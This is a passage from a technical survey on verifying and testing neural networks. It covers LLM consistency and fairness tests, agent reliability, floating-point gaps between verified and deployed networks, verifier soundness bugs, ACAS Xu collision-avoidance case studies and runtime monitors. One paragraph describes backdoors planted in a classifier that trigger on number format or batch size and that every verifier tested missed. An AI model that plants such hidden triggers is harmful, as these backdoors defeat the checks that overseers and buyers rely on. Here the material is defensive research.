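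Paraphrase tests are metamorphic tests, so they need no correct answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses such tests for models whose answers people cannot easily verify. If a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, each relation below is a k-safety property:

| Relation | Requirement | Runs in a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equivalent answers | 2 |
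| Negation | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 2 |
| Monotonicity | The forecast 100-metre world record never rises from one year to a later one | 2 |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only a protected attribute does not change the decision | 2 |
| Transitivity | A model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | 3 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a consistency violation by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5, a trader can trade on both questions for a guaranteed profit of 0.043 in the paper's units. The profit would be 0 if the second probability were 0.3.

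Models that answer questions very accurately can still fail when the questions are logically reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 350 families of related questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but was consistent throughout only 60.3% of the families. It did worst on the contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the street is wet" into "if the street is not wet, it is not raining". More reasoning raised its family consistency to 85.4%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without more reasoning. The best model, o4-mini, reached 96.9%.

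Transitivity can fail even when every pair of answers looks reasonable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked models to compare violations of different moral principles. Among the four most severe groups of violations, Llama 4 was intransitive in seven of eight sets of comparisons, and it became intransitive in the eighth when the two situations in each comparison were swapped.

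When a model's outputs are random, two different answers no longer prove a violation. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) starts from the standard definition of counterfactual fairness, which requires each outcome to have the same probability regardless of the protected attribute. No fixed number of runs can refute a claim about probabilities with certainty, so this requirement is not a k-safety property and needs a statistical test.

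*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) requires similar behaviour on the task, rather than identical text, for open-ended answers. It uses similarity scores to compare the meaning of responses. Each test case states the purpose of the prompt, the context, the variants and an acceptable threshold.

### Separating bias from general sensitivity

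In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. The model still violates the fairness requirement, because patients who differ only in gender get different answers. But training against gender bias may not help a model that reacts to any rewording.

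The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the swap. On one medical question, raising the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60% increased a small Llama model's rate of changed answers from 6% to 14%. Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to recheck an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The study had only 100 cases, so it could have missed small effects.

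Identical runs alone are too weak a baseline. Of 24 comparisons in the same data, 14 showed more change than identical runs did, but 12 of those 14 did not differ significantly from paraphrases. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that graded call-centre staff. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41% of its judgements when details irrelevant to performance changed, and 1.33% between baseline runs. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 10.88% and 9.00%. The edits caused real variation in Claude's judgements, but without a paraphrase baseline, that variation may not be specific to the attributes tested.

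Counting changed answers can also miss a bias. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But a swap to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 38%. The model's probabilities were usually so close to 0% or 100% that this shift did not change its answer.

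### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, to carry out a task. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so an early difference can grow. If two runs have a 99% chance of making the same choice at each step, they have a 61% chance of making the same choices for 50 steps.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. It ran each task five times with identical instructions and with five paraphrases, and set the temperature to 0 for models that allowed it. For a task with success rate p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², so five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

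Outcome consistency was low for all the models and had improved little despite two years of progress. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated tool failures better than reworded instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the original prompts. This ratio can miss disagreement between prompts. In the example of two prompts with 80% accuracy each, the ratio is a perfect 1 even if 40% of outcomes differ.

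The final outcome also doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent may issue the right refund in two runs but open another customer's file in one of them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the whole sequence of actions, which can also help predict failures. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested six models on 19 tasks in a total of 1,140 runs. When an agent used similar tools in a similar order each time, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when it did not. Easier tasks may explain part of the gap. Differences in the details passed to the tools were not significantly related to success.

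### What has been certified for transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and verifiers have to enclose the products in a transformer's attention layers between flat surfaces. If the two factors, q and k, both lie between 0 and 1, an older method uses the upper bound q·k ≤ q. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18 but this bound is 0.9.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a second bound, q·k ≤ k, which is 0.2 here. The smaller of the two bounds equals q − ReLU(q − k), so a verifier can apply the straight-line bounds it already has for ReLU.

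They tested ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. When a model had six layers, the slower of their two methods certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's. On one data set it took an average of 16 minutes per task, compared with 11 seconds.

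These proofs cover only changes to the list of numbers that represents a single word inside the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around those numbers may contain few meaningful words. The proofs don't cover paraphrases, which change many words and often the length of the text. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) calculates the tightest softmax bounds that ranges of scores allow, but its tests also used small models, on image data sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. None of these results covers a model that writes long answers.

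*BEAVER* (2025) proves bounds on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt meets a requirement. It checks possible responses against the requirement and separately adds up the probabilities of those that comply and those that fail. If these totals are 0.7 and 0.1, the probability of compliance lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The bounds involve no sampling error, but they don't cover rewordings of the prompt.

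For larger models and many prompts, statistical certificates are the practical option. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a tester draws independent prompts from a stated distribution, counts the acceptable outputs and calculates a confidence interval. The same method works for pairs of prompts. If a tester draws 1,000 random questions and a random paraphrase of each, and the answers disagree for 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate is about 1.2% to 3.1%. This method requires access only to the model's answers, but it bounds the average over that distribution, not the effect of the worst paraphrase.

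When an agent is tested, each whole run counts as one independent trial. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on the earlier ones, so a thousand steps from ten runs do not count as a thousand trials. Probabilities estimated from these runs must be estimated again whenever the developer updates the model.

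## Checking that the proof applies to the deployed network

A verifier analyses a mathematical function, which it usually reads from a file. The finished product runs a program that may round numbers differently, prepare the inputs in separate code or contain a newer network. A correct proof can therefore fail to cover the system in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe most of the differences in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*:

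| Difference | What the proof usually covers | What may run instead |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Exact real numbers | 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers |
| Quantisation | The original weights | Weights rounded to 8-bit integers |
| Preprocessing | The numbers that enter the network | Sensor readings that other code resizes and rescales first |
| Compilation | The layers in the file | A program that merges layers or reorders sums |
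| Version | The network at the time of the proof | A retrained network |

The verifier may also contain a bug, and then the proof can be wrong even for the function in the file.

### When rounding changes the class

Take the example network within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.124 around (0.5, 0.5). The output is at most 1.248, so a verifier can prove class A with a margin of only 0.002. Now suppose a chip stores each hidden value as a whole number of steps from 0 to 255, which stand for the range from 0 to 2. One step is 2/255, or about 0.0078. For the input (0.624, 0.533), the chip calculates:

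| Quantity | Exact value | Exact number of steps | Steps on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 1.157 | 147.52 | 148 |
| x1 − x2 | 0.091 | 11.60 | 12 |
| Output | 1.248 | 159.12 | 160 |

Since 160 steps stand for 1.255, the chip returns class B.

Proving a stricter bound on the exact output solves the problem. Each hidden value is off by at most half a step, so the output is off by at most one step. If the verifier proves that the exact output is at most 1.242 instead of 1.25, the chip's output is safe too. This reduces the largest provable radius from 0.125 to 0.121. In a deeper network, later layers can enlarge the rounding errors of earlier ones, so the margin has to account for the errors from every layer.

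Floating-point errors are usually much smaller, but they depend on the order of the additions and on the number format. For example, calculating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate robustness claims. They searched for inputs to an existing network that contradicted a complete verifier's results.

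In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in an MNIST classifier, triggered by the number format or the order of additions. One version was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit numbers. Another version's accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11% on the same graphics processor when the batch size changed from 10 images to 1. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoor that depends on the number format. They planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not suggest that ordinary networks change this much, but it matters to anyone who buys a network from a supplier they do not trust.

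Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if they are computed with exactly the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the network. This requires a runtime that always calculates in the same order. Integer arithmetic removes the dependence on order as long as no sum exceeds the allowed range, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that quantised networks need different verification methods.

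### Changes around the network

A change in preprocessing can change what a radius means. In the earlier thermometer example, the software divided temperatures by 100, so a radius of 0.01 covered an error of 1 °C. If an update divides by 80 instead, the same radius covers only 0.8 °C. The proof about the network is still correct, but it no longer covers the thermometer's full 1 °C error.

Conversely, a verifier may check inputs that the deployed network can never receive. If the software encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, a verifier often allows every value in between, because checking the two cases separately takes more computation. It may then return a counterexample with the value 0.97, which no real input can have. A proof over the whole range is still valid for the deployed network, because the range includes both 0 and 1.

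Most verifiers read networks in ONNX, a common exchange format. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, converting a network to ONNX is still largely manual, and nobody verifies the result. The runtime may then merge layers, compute the same convolution with different algorithms depending on the workload, or use its own approximation of exponentials.

Retraining always requires a new proof, even with the same code and data. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which a network's accuracy differed by 2.9% when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms.

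### Measuring the difference in aircraft software

Developers of aircraft software often train a model on one computer and install it on a very different one. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, propose a way to handle this difference in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. The installed model preserves the trained model's semantics if it meets every accuracy limit that the trained model met.

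The method calculates how far the installed model's outputs can differ from the trained model's and still be acceptable. In one example, a trained model that estimates a helicopter's weight had a mean absolute error of 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, so the outputs can differ by up to 0.017. The strictest accuracy measure allows a difference of only 0.008. Engineers can then compare the two models without knowing the correct answers.

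Valot and colleagues ran the weight model in several number formats on 4,288 test samples:

| Number format | Largest difference in output | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
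| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

Two formats with the same number of bits can give different results. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has 11 bits of precision and BF16 has only 8, because BF16 uses more of its bits to cover a wider range of values.

These differences come from test samples, so another input could produce a larger one. Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future research. Preserving accuracy is also a weaker goal than preserving a robustness proof. A difference of 0.003 is acceptable for the weight model's accuracy, but it could reverse a decision proved with a margin of 0.002.

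Making the deployed network match the trained one bit for bit would make these calculations unnecessary. This requires fixing the number format, the order of operations and how the hardware performs them, which takes substantial resources.

### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers. The proofs were unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver. No participant had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so no one could have detected the error from the results alone.

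Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) designed *SoundnessBench*, the source of the competition benchmark mentioned earlier, to catch such errors. They trained small networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of the perturbation set and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept each of these planted counterexamples only if AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts both failed to find it. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks.

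The benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of the false requirements. With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" 10, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches of an image with their averages. Both tools calculated bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, which treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Verifiers that share the code for calculating bounds can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

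Converting logical formulas into networks is another way to obtain known answers. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark does this with 50 formulas known to be satisfiable and 50 known to be unsatisfiable.

Counterexamples can be wrong too. In 2025 the competition organisers asked for each counterexample's input and the network's output on it. Some outputs were missing, and others did not match those of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, so they discarded all the reported outputs and ran the inputs again. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the same counterexample could violate a requirement on one computer but not on another.

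Tolerating small numerical differences could let one tool prove a requirement while another refutes it, and both would count as correct. Within a radius of 0.125, the example network's output is at most 1.25, so class A is correct everywhere. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input (0.625, 0.625) would count as a counterexample because its output is exactly 1.25.

The 2026 rules avoid this contradiction. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the organisers run each input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. This makes borderline decisions repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output does not establish which answer is mathematically right.

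### Proofs that a small program can check

Checking a verifier's entire code is rarely practical. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms and calls verifying it directly "close to infeasible". Instead, the verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check.

The earlier branch-and-bound proof for the example network, with a radius of 0.1, has two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the output is 2·x1, so the proof multiplies the input limit x1 ≤ 0.6 by 2. If x1 ≤ x2, the output is x1 + x2, so the proof adds the limits x1 ≤ 0.6 and x2 ≤ 0.6. The certificate only needs to record the two cases and the multipliers, which are 2 in the first case and 1 for each limit in the second. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic, without having to search.

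*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores such multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding in the original solver cannot make a false proof pass. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time to check one certificate grows only linearly with the size of the constraints and the fractions. But branch and bound can produce a huge number of cases, each with its own certificate.

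*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shrinks proofs by removing facts that the verifier learned but the proof does not need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. *PICID* (2025) tested writing proofs in Alethe, a general proof format. For requirements that were true, verification took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long as with Marabou's own proof format. Proof checking also caught flaws, because the tool either could not construct a correct proof or left a gap at the suspicious step.

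The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's original checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect its result. Researchers later wrote a version with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a language in which they could also prove the checker correct. This version is slower than the original. The competition does not yet require proofs, though Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

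A certificate protects against errors in the verifier, but not against the other differences. If the certificate describes the network using real-number arithmetic, a checker can accept it even though the 8-bit chip above returns the wrong class.

### Declaring what the proof is about

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version of the VNN-LIB query language in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues explained its foundations in May 2026. Every input and output now has a declared number type, such as 32-bit floating point. A user who chooses the type "real" instead allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network.

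The new version also removes the need to merge two copies of a network into a single file that differs from the one in the product. A query can now declare a network twice and state that both declarations refer to the same file. It can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as an original and its quantised version. A verifier could then try to prove a limit on how much the two differ for every input in a set, whereas Valot and colleagues measured the difference only on samples.

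The standard has a formal semantics, which defines precisely what each query means mathematically. Roy and colleagues wrote this semantics in Agda, a language with a proof checker. This rules out inconsistencies in the standard but does not check the verifiers that use it.

The meaning of a query still depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes the convolution operator only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". ONNX also does not fix the order of additions. Valot and colleagues point out that it does not define the result when a number exceeds its range, as 127 + 1 does with signed 8-bit integers. Roy and colleagues therefore leave a place in the standard for these definitions, which each version of ONNX would have to supply. A working group began writing them for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release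 date by 2026.

Adoption has been quick. All 24 regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition included queries in version 2.0, and four of the six extended ones used only that version. One of these four benchmarks tests monotonicity in networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Before accepting a proof for a deployed network, a reviewer should ask for the following:

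1. **Matching files.** A checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) can confirm that the verified network is the one in the product. If the developer quantised or converted the network afterwards, the reviewer needs a new proof or a proved limit on the difference.
2. **The exact query.** It should come with its number types and the versions of VNN-LIB and ONNX. The type "real" means that rounding still needs a separate argument.
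3. **The margin and the numerical error.** The smallest proved margin must exceed the largest possible effect of rounding on the target hardware. For a classifier that compares two scores, the errors in both scores count.
4. **The preprocessing code.** The developer should state the allowed changes in sensor units and show how they become changes to the network's input.
5. **The runtime settings.** These include the compiler version, batch size and any automatic choice of algorithm. A change to any of them is a reason to check the numerical error again.
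6. **Evidence about the verifier.** The best evidence is a certificate that an independent checker has accepted. Otherwise, the reviewer can ask for results on problems with known answers and for a second verifier that does not share the first one's bound calculations.
7. **Tests on the device.** Running known counterexamples and the inputs with the smallest margins on the product itself can reveal a mismatch that the documents miss.

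## From a robust model to a safe system

A robustness score is a share of test inputs, whereas a safety requirement usually limits how often something harmful may happen per flight, hour or journey. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under attack, but a camera using it would not necessarily fail on the other 26.29%. Most of those failures need a particular input change that may never occur in use. To cause harm, the error would also have to last long enough and get past the system's other protections. But the score leaves out causes of failure outside the perturbation set, such as a blocked lens, so the system could fail more often than the score suggests.

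### From a hazard to a limit for the network

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a network's accuracy requirement from a hazard. Its example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, which uses a network to detect No Entry signs in camera images. The network processes 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.

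| Step | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft enters a closed area without an alert | The analysis has found all the relevant hazards |
| System requirement | At most one alert malfunction per 1,000 flight hours | The effect is minor, because the pilot also looks for signs |
| Component requirement | At most 2 missed signs in 10,000 | Flights last four hours and pass two signs on average |
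| Model requirement | The network misses the sign in at most 10% of images | Errors in different images are independent |
| Evidence | A test on at least 26,393 images | The images are independent and represent real use |

If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in at least seven of 12 images is

sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. This is a quarter of the limit of 0.0002. But if all 12 images of a sign always give the same result, the system misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

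Pai acknowledges that consecutive video images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set the requirement, not to verify that a system meets it. A tester therefore has to check whole approaches to signs as well as single images. About 15,000 independent approaches without a miss would support the limit of 0.0002 with 95% confidence. This kind of test cannot practically confirm much stricter limits, such as one in a billion.

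Pai leaves robustness to future work, but suggests reserving part of the permitted error rate for failures caused by perturbed or abnormal inputs.

### What dependence does to the result

The pilot is a second protection, so the hazard requires both the pilot and the braking system to miss a sign. Suppose that a flight passes two signs, the network misses 10% of images and the pilot overlooks one sign in 1,000. The pilot's rate is an assumption for this example. These averages are the same in every row below:

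| Common cause of errors | System misses the sign | Pilot misses it too | Both miss, per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Glare spoils all 12 images in 1% of approaches | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 |
| The same glare also causes all the pilot's misses | 1% | 10% | 1 in 500 |

The last result is 20,000 times as frequent as the first, although neither the network nor the pilot is less accurate on average. A safety analysis therefore needs evidence about which conditions cause errors and whether the backup fails in the same conditions.

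### Ten properties of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its advisories are a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no manoeuvre is needed. The original design looks up each advisory in a table of over 2 GB. Because aircraft computers have little memory, researchers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB.

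Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects the network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an SMT solver designed for ReLU and used it to check ten properties of these networks. Lower scores are better in this system.

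| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 and 4 | If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved |
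| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Advice is consistent in one region, such as "strong right" when an aircraft is near on the left | 1 each | All proved |
| 7 | With a large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | With a large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The solver proved 130 of the 171 combinations of network and property. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the other aircraft is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. An engineer has to judge whether each violation is dangerous, because the formula alone does not show this.

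*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) measures what fraction of the input region violates property 2. For three networks, its method narrowed this fraction to a range less than 0.7% wide within an hour. The calculation treats all inputs in the region as equally likely, which they are not in real air traffic, so the result is not a failure rate in use.

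Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs to one network. For three of them, the network gave the same advisory everywhere within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. For the other two, the largest radius without a change in advisory was between 0.025 and 0.05. All these checks concern a single advisory and do not cover the aircraft's path after it turns.

### When the networks steer an aircraft

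A closed-loop analysis includes the aircraft's movement, which determines the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks in this way under favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory immediately and the other aircraft flew straight. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation:

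1. Divide all possible collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those states to a grid and run the networks on them, keeping only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier state remains, which rules out the collision, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which gives a complete path to a collision.

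They replayed these paths without rounding and usually found a real collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a local robustness proof around one would not normally include the other.

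Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for a version that rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found a collision when the system used the original networks.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking. In 150 million encounters of the second kind, no collision occurred when the aircraft controlled by the networks flew faster than 343 feet per second.

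### A network with a table of its errors

If a trusted table exists, developers can check the network against every entry. A safety net keeps a small table of corrections for the entries the network gets wrong. The system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no correction. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built safety nets for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for horizontal and one for vertical advisories.

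| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the correction table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Both systems fit into the 512 MB of memory in a current flight computer, while a full table would need at least 4 GiB. On a workstation, they computed each advisory in less than 0.1 milliseconds, and only one is needed per second.

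The result matches the trusted table at every grid point, but real inputs usually lie between these points. The system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate. The horizontal table has only 41 values for each angle, an average of 9° apart, so rounding can matter. An earlier safety-net study proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one time setting.

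Christensen and colleagues caution that the sizes do not apply to the full ACAS X. Their horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, and each part of the full ACAS Xu table could have over a billion entries. A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the trusted table, and it cannot help an image classifier because nobody can list the right answer for every image.

### Proving a whole control loop

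Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from a set of starting states. They bound the network's commands for the whole set and calculate where those commands could take the system by the next control step. The next step starts from the resulting set, so small overestimates compound. If every step made the set 1% too wide, it would be about 145 times too wide after 500 steps.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly comparison of such verifiers. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks, the same ones as in 2025. The table combines their best results:

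| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All requirements proved | Adaptive cruise control, a cart with a rotating weight, a simple car model, a single pendulum, attitude control, a quadrotor, robot navigation |
| Some proved, others violated | Double pendulum, vertical collision avoidance |
| Violated | Airplane |
| Proved only for a smaller set of starting states | A pole balanced on a cart, spacecraft docking |

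CORA fully decided 20 of its 23 tasks, CROWN-Reach 21 of 22 and JuliaReach 15 of 17. They had decided essentially the same tasks in 2025. The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and 12 inputs. The cart-pole task is hard partly because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps.

Whether a system meets its safety requirement can depend on how the parts outside the neural network behave. In the collision-avoidance benchmark, one aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. The tools proved that the system meets the requirement if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst. The requirement is stricter than avoiding a near-collision, because the aircraft must keep 100 feet of vertical separation during the first ten seconds, when they are still at least 15 seconds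 from meeting horizontally.

The verification result also depends on the controller's timing. Unlike the other tools, immrax models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under this model, the single pendulum violates its requirement, although the other three tools proved that the original version satisfies it.

### Comparing decisions while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks a system during use. To check global robustness, it can store past inputs and outputs and raise an alarm when a new input is close to an old one but their outputs are far apart. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a monitor of the example network would raise an alarm if (0.65, 0.65) arrived after (0.6, 0.6), because their classes differ. The alarm does not show that either decision is wrong.

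*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool Clemont for this purpose. Comparing each new input with all earlier ones gets slower as the history grows, so one of Clemont's methods divides the input space into boxes as wide as the radius and compares only inputs in the same or neighbouring boxes. For ℓ∞ distance, Clemont can also divide the coordinates among several processors, since two inputs are close only if they are close in every coordinate.

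The monitor uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so its speed does not depend on the size of the network. Gupta and colleagues report times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision, for models with over 350 million parameters and inputs of up to 150,500 values. They also ran it on a sequence of 10.5 million decisions with at most 24 input values each.

A few seconds may be acceptable for a loan decision but is too long for a car's camera. Memory is also a limit, since the largest images required machines with 256 GB, while most of the tests ran on laptops with 8 GB. Storing the raw values of ten such images per second as 32-bit numbers would take about 22 GB per hour.

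Models trained for robustness or fairness triggered fewer alarms in these tests, but most still triggered some. The image tests included deliberately altered pictures, so their alarm rates are not estimates of the rates in ordinary use. The monitor misses any error that the network makes consistently, and it cannot warn of an error on the first input of its kind.

### The cost of declining to answer

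A system can also reject inputs on which the network has low confidence. This helps only if the network tends to have low confidence when it is wrong, which is often not the case for adversarial examples, and if the system has a safe alternative. A loan application can go to a human, but a collision-avoidance system has no neutral option because giving no advice leaves the aircraft on its present course.

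Rejections make the system available less often. The version of the example network that returns ⊥ near the class boundary rejects about 14% of the domain for ε = 0.1 and 28% for ε = 0.2. In practice, the share of rejected inputs depends on how many real inputs lie near the boundary. As with errors, the timing of rejections matters. A camera system can usually tolerate losing an occasional image, but fog could make it unavailable for hours.

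In the braking system, rejecting uncertain detections would reduce false alarms, but each rejected image of a real sign counts as a miss. If these rejections raise the miss rate from 10% to 15%, then even with independent errors, the chance of missing the sign altogether rises from 0.005% to 0.067%, more than three times the limit.

### Whether local proofs help a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Local robustness proofs arguably add little to a safety case. As described earlier, they cover only inputs near those checked, and the network's original answer may be wrong. They also do not establish that errors in successive images are independent. Bak and Tran add that properties of a single advisory cannot prove safety, because they leave out how the aircraft responds.

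However, a proof about single runs can complete a safety argument if the rest of the argument specifies what the network must do. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) takes this approach to vertical collision avoidance. Earlier researchers had proved that a set of manoeuvres is safe, so the verifier only has to check that the network always chooses from that set. The result holds for unlimited time, and the verifier does not have to analyse the aircraft's movement together with the network.

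Robust training can also make a closed-loop proof easier. In the robot navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of inputs. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

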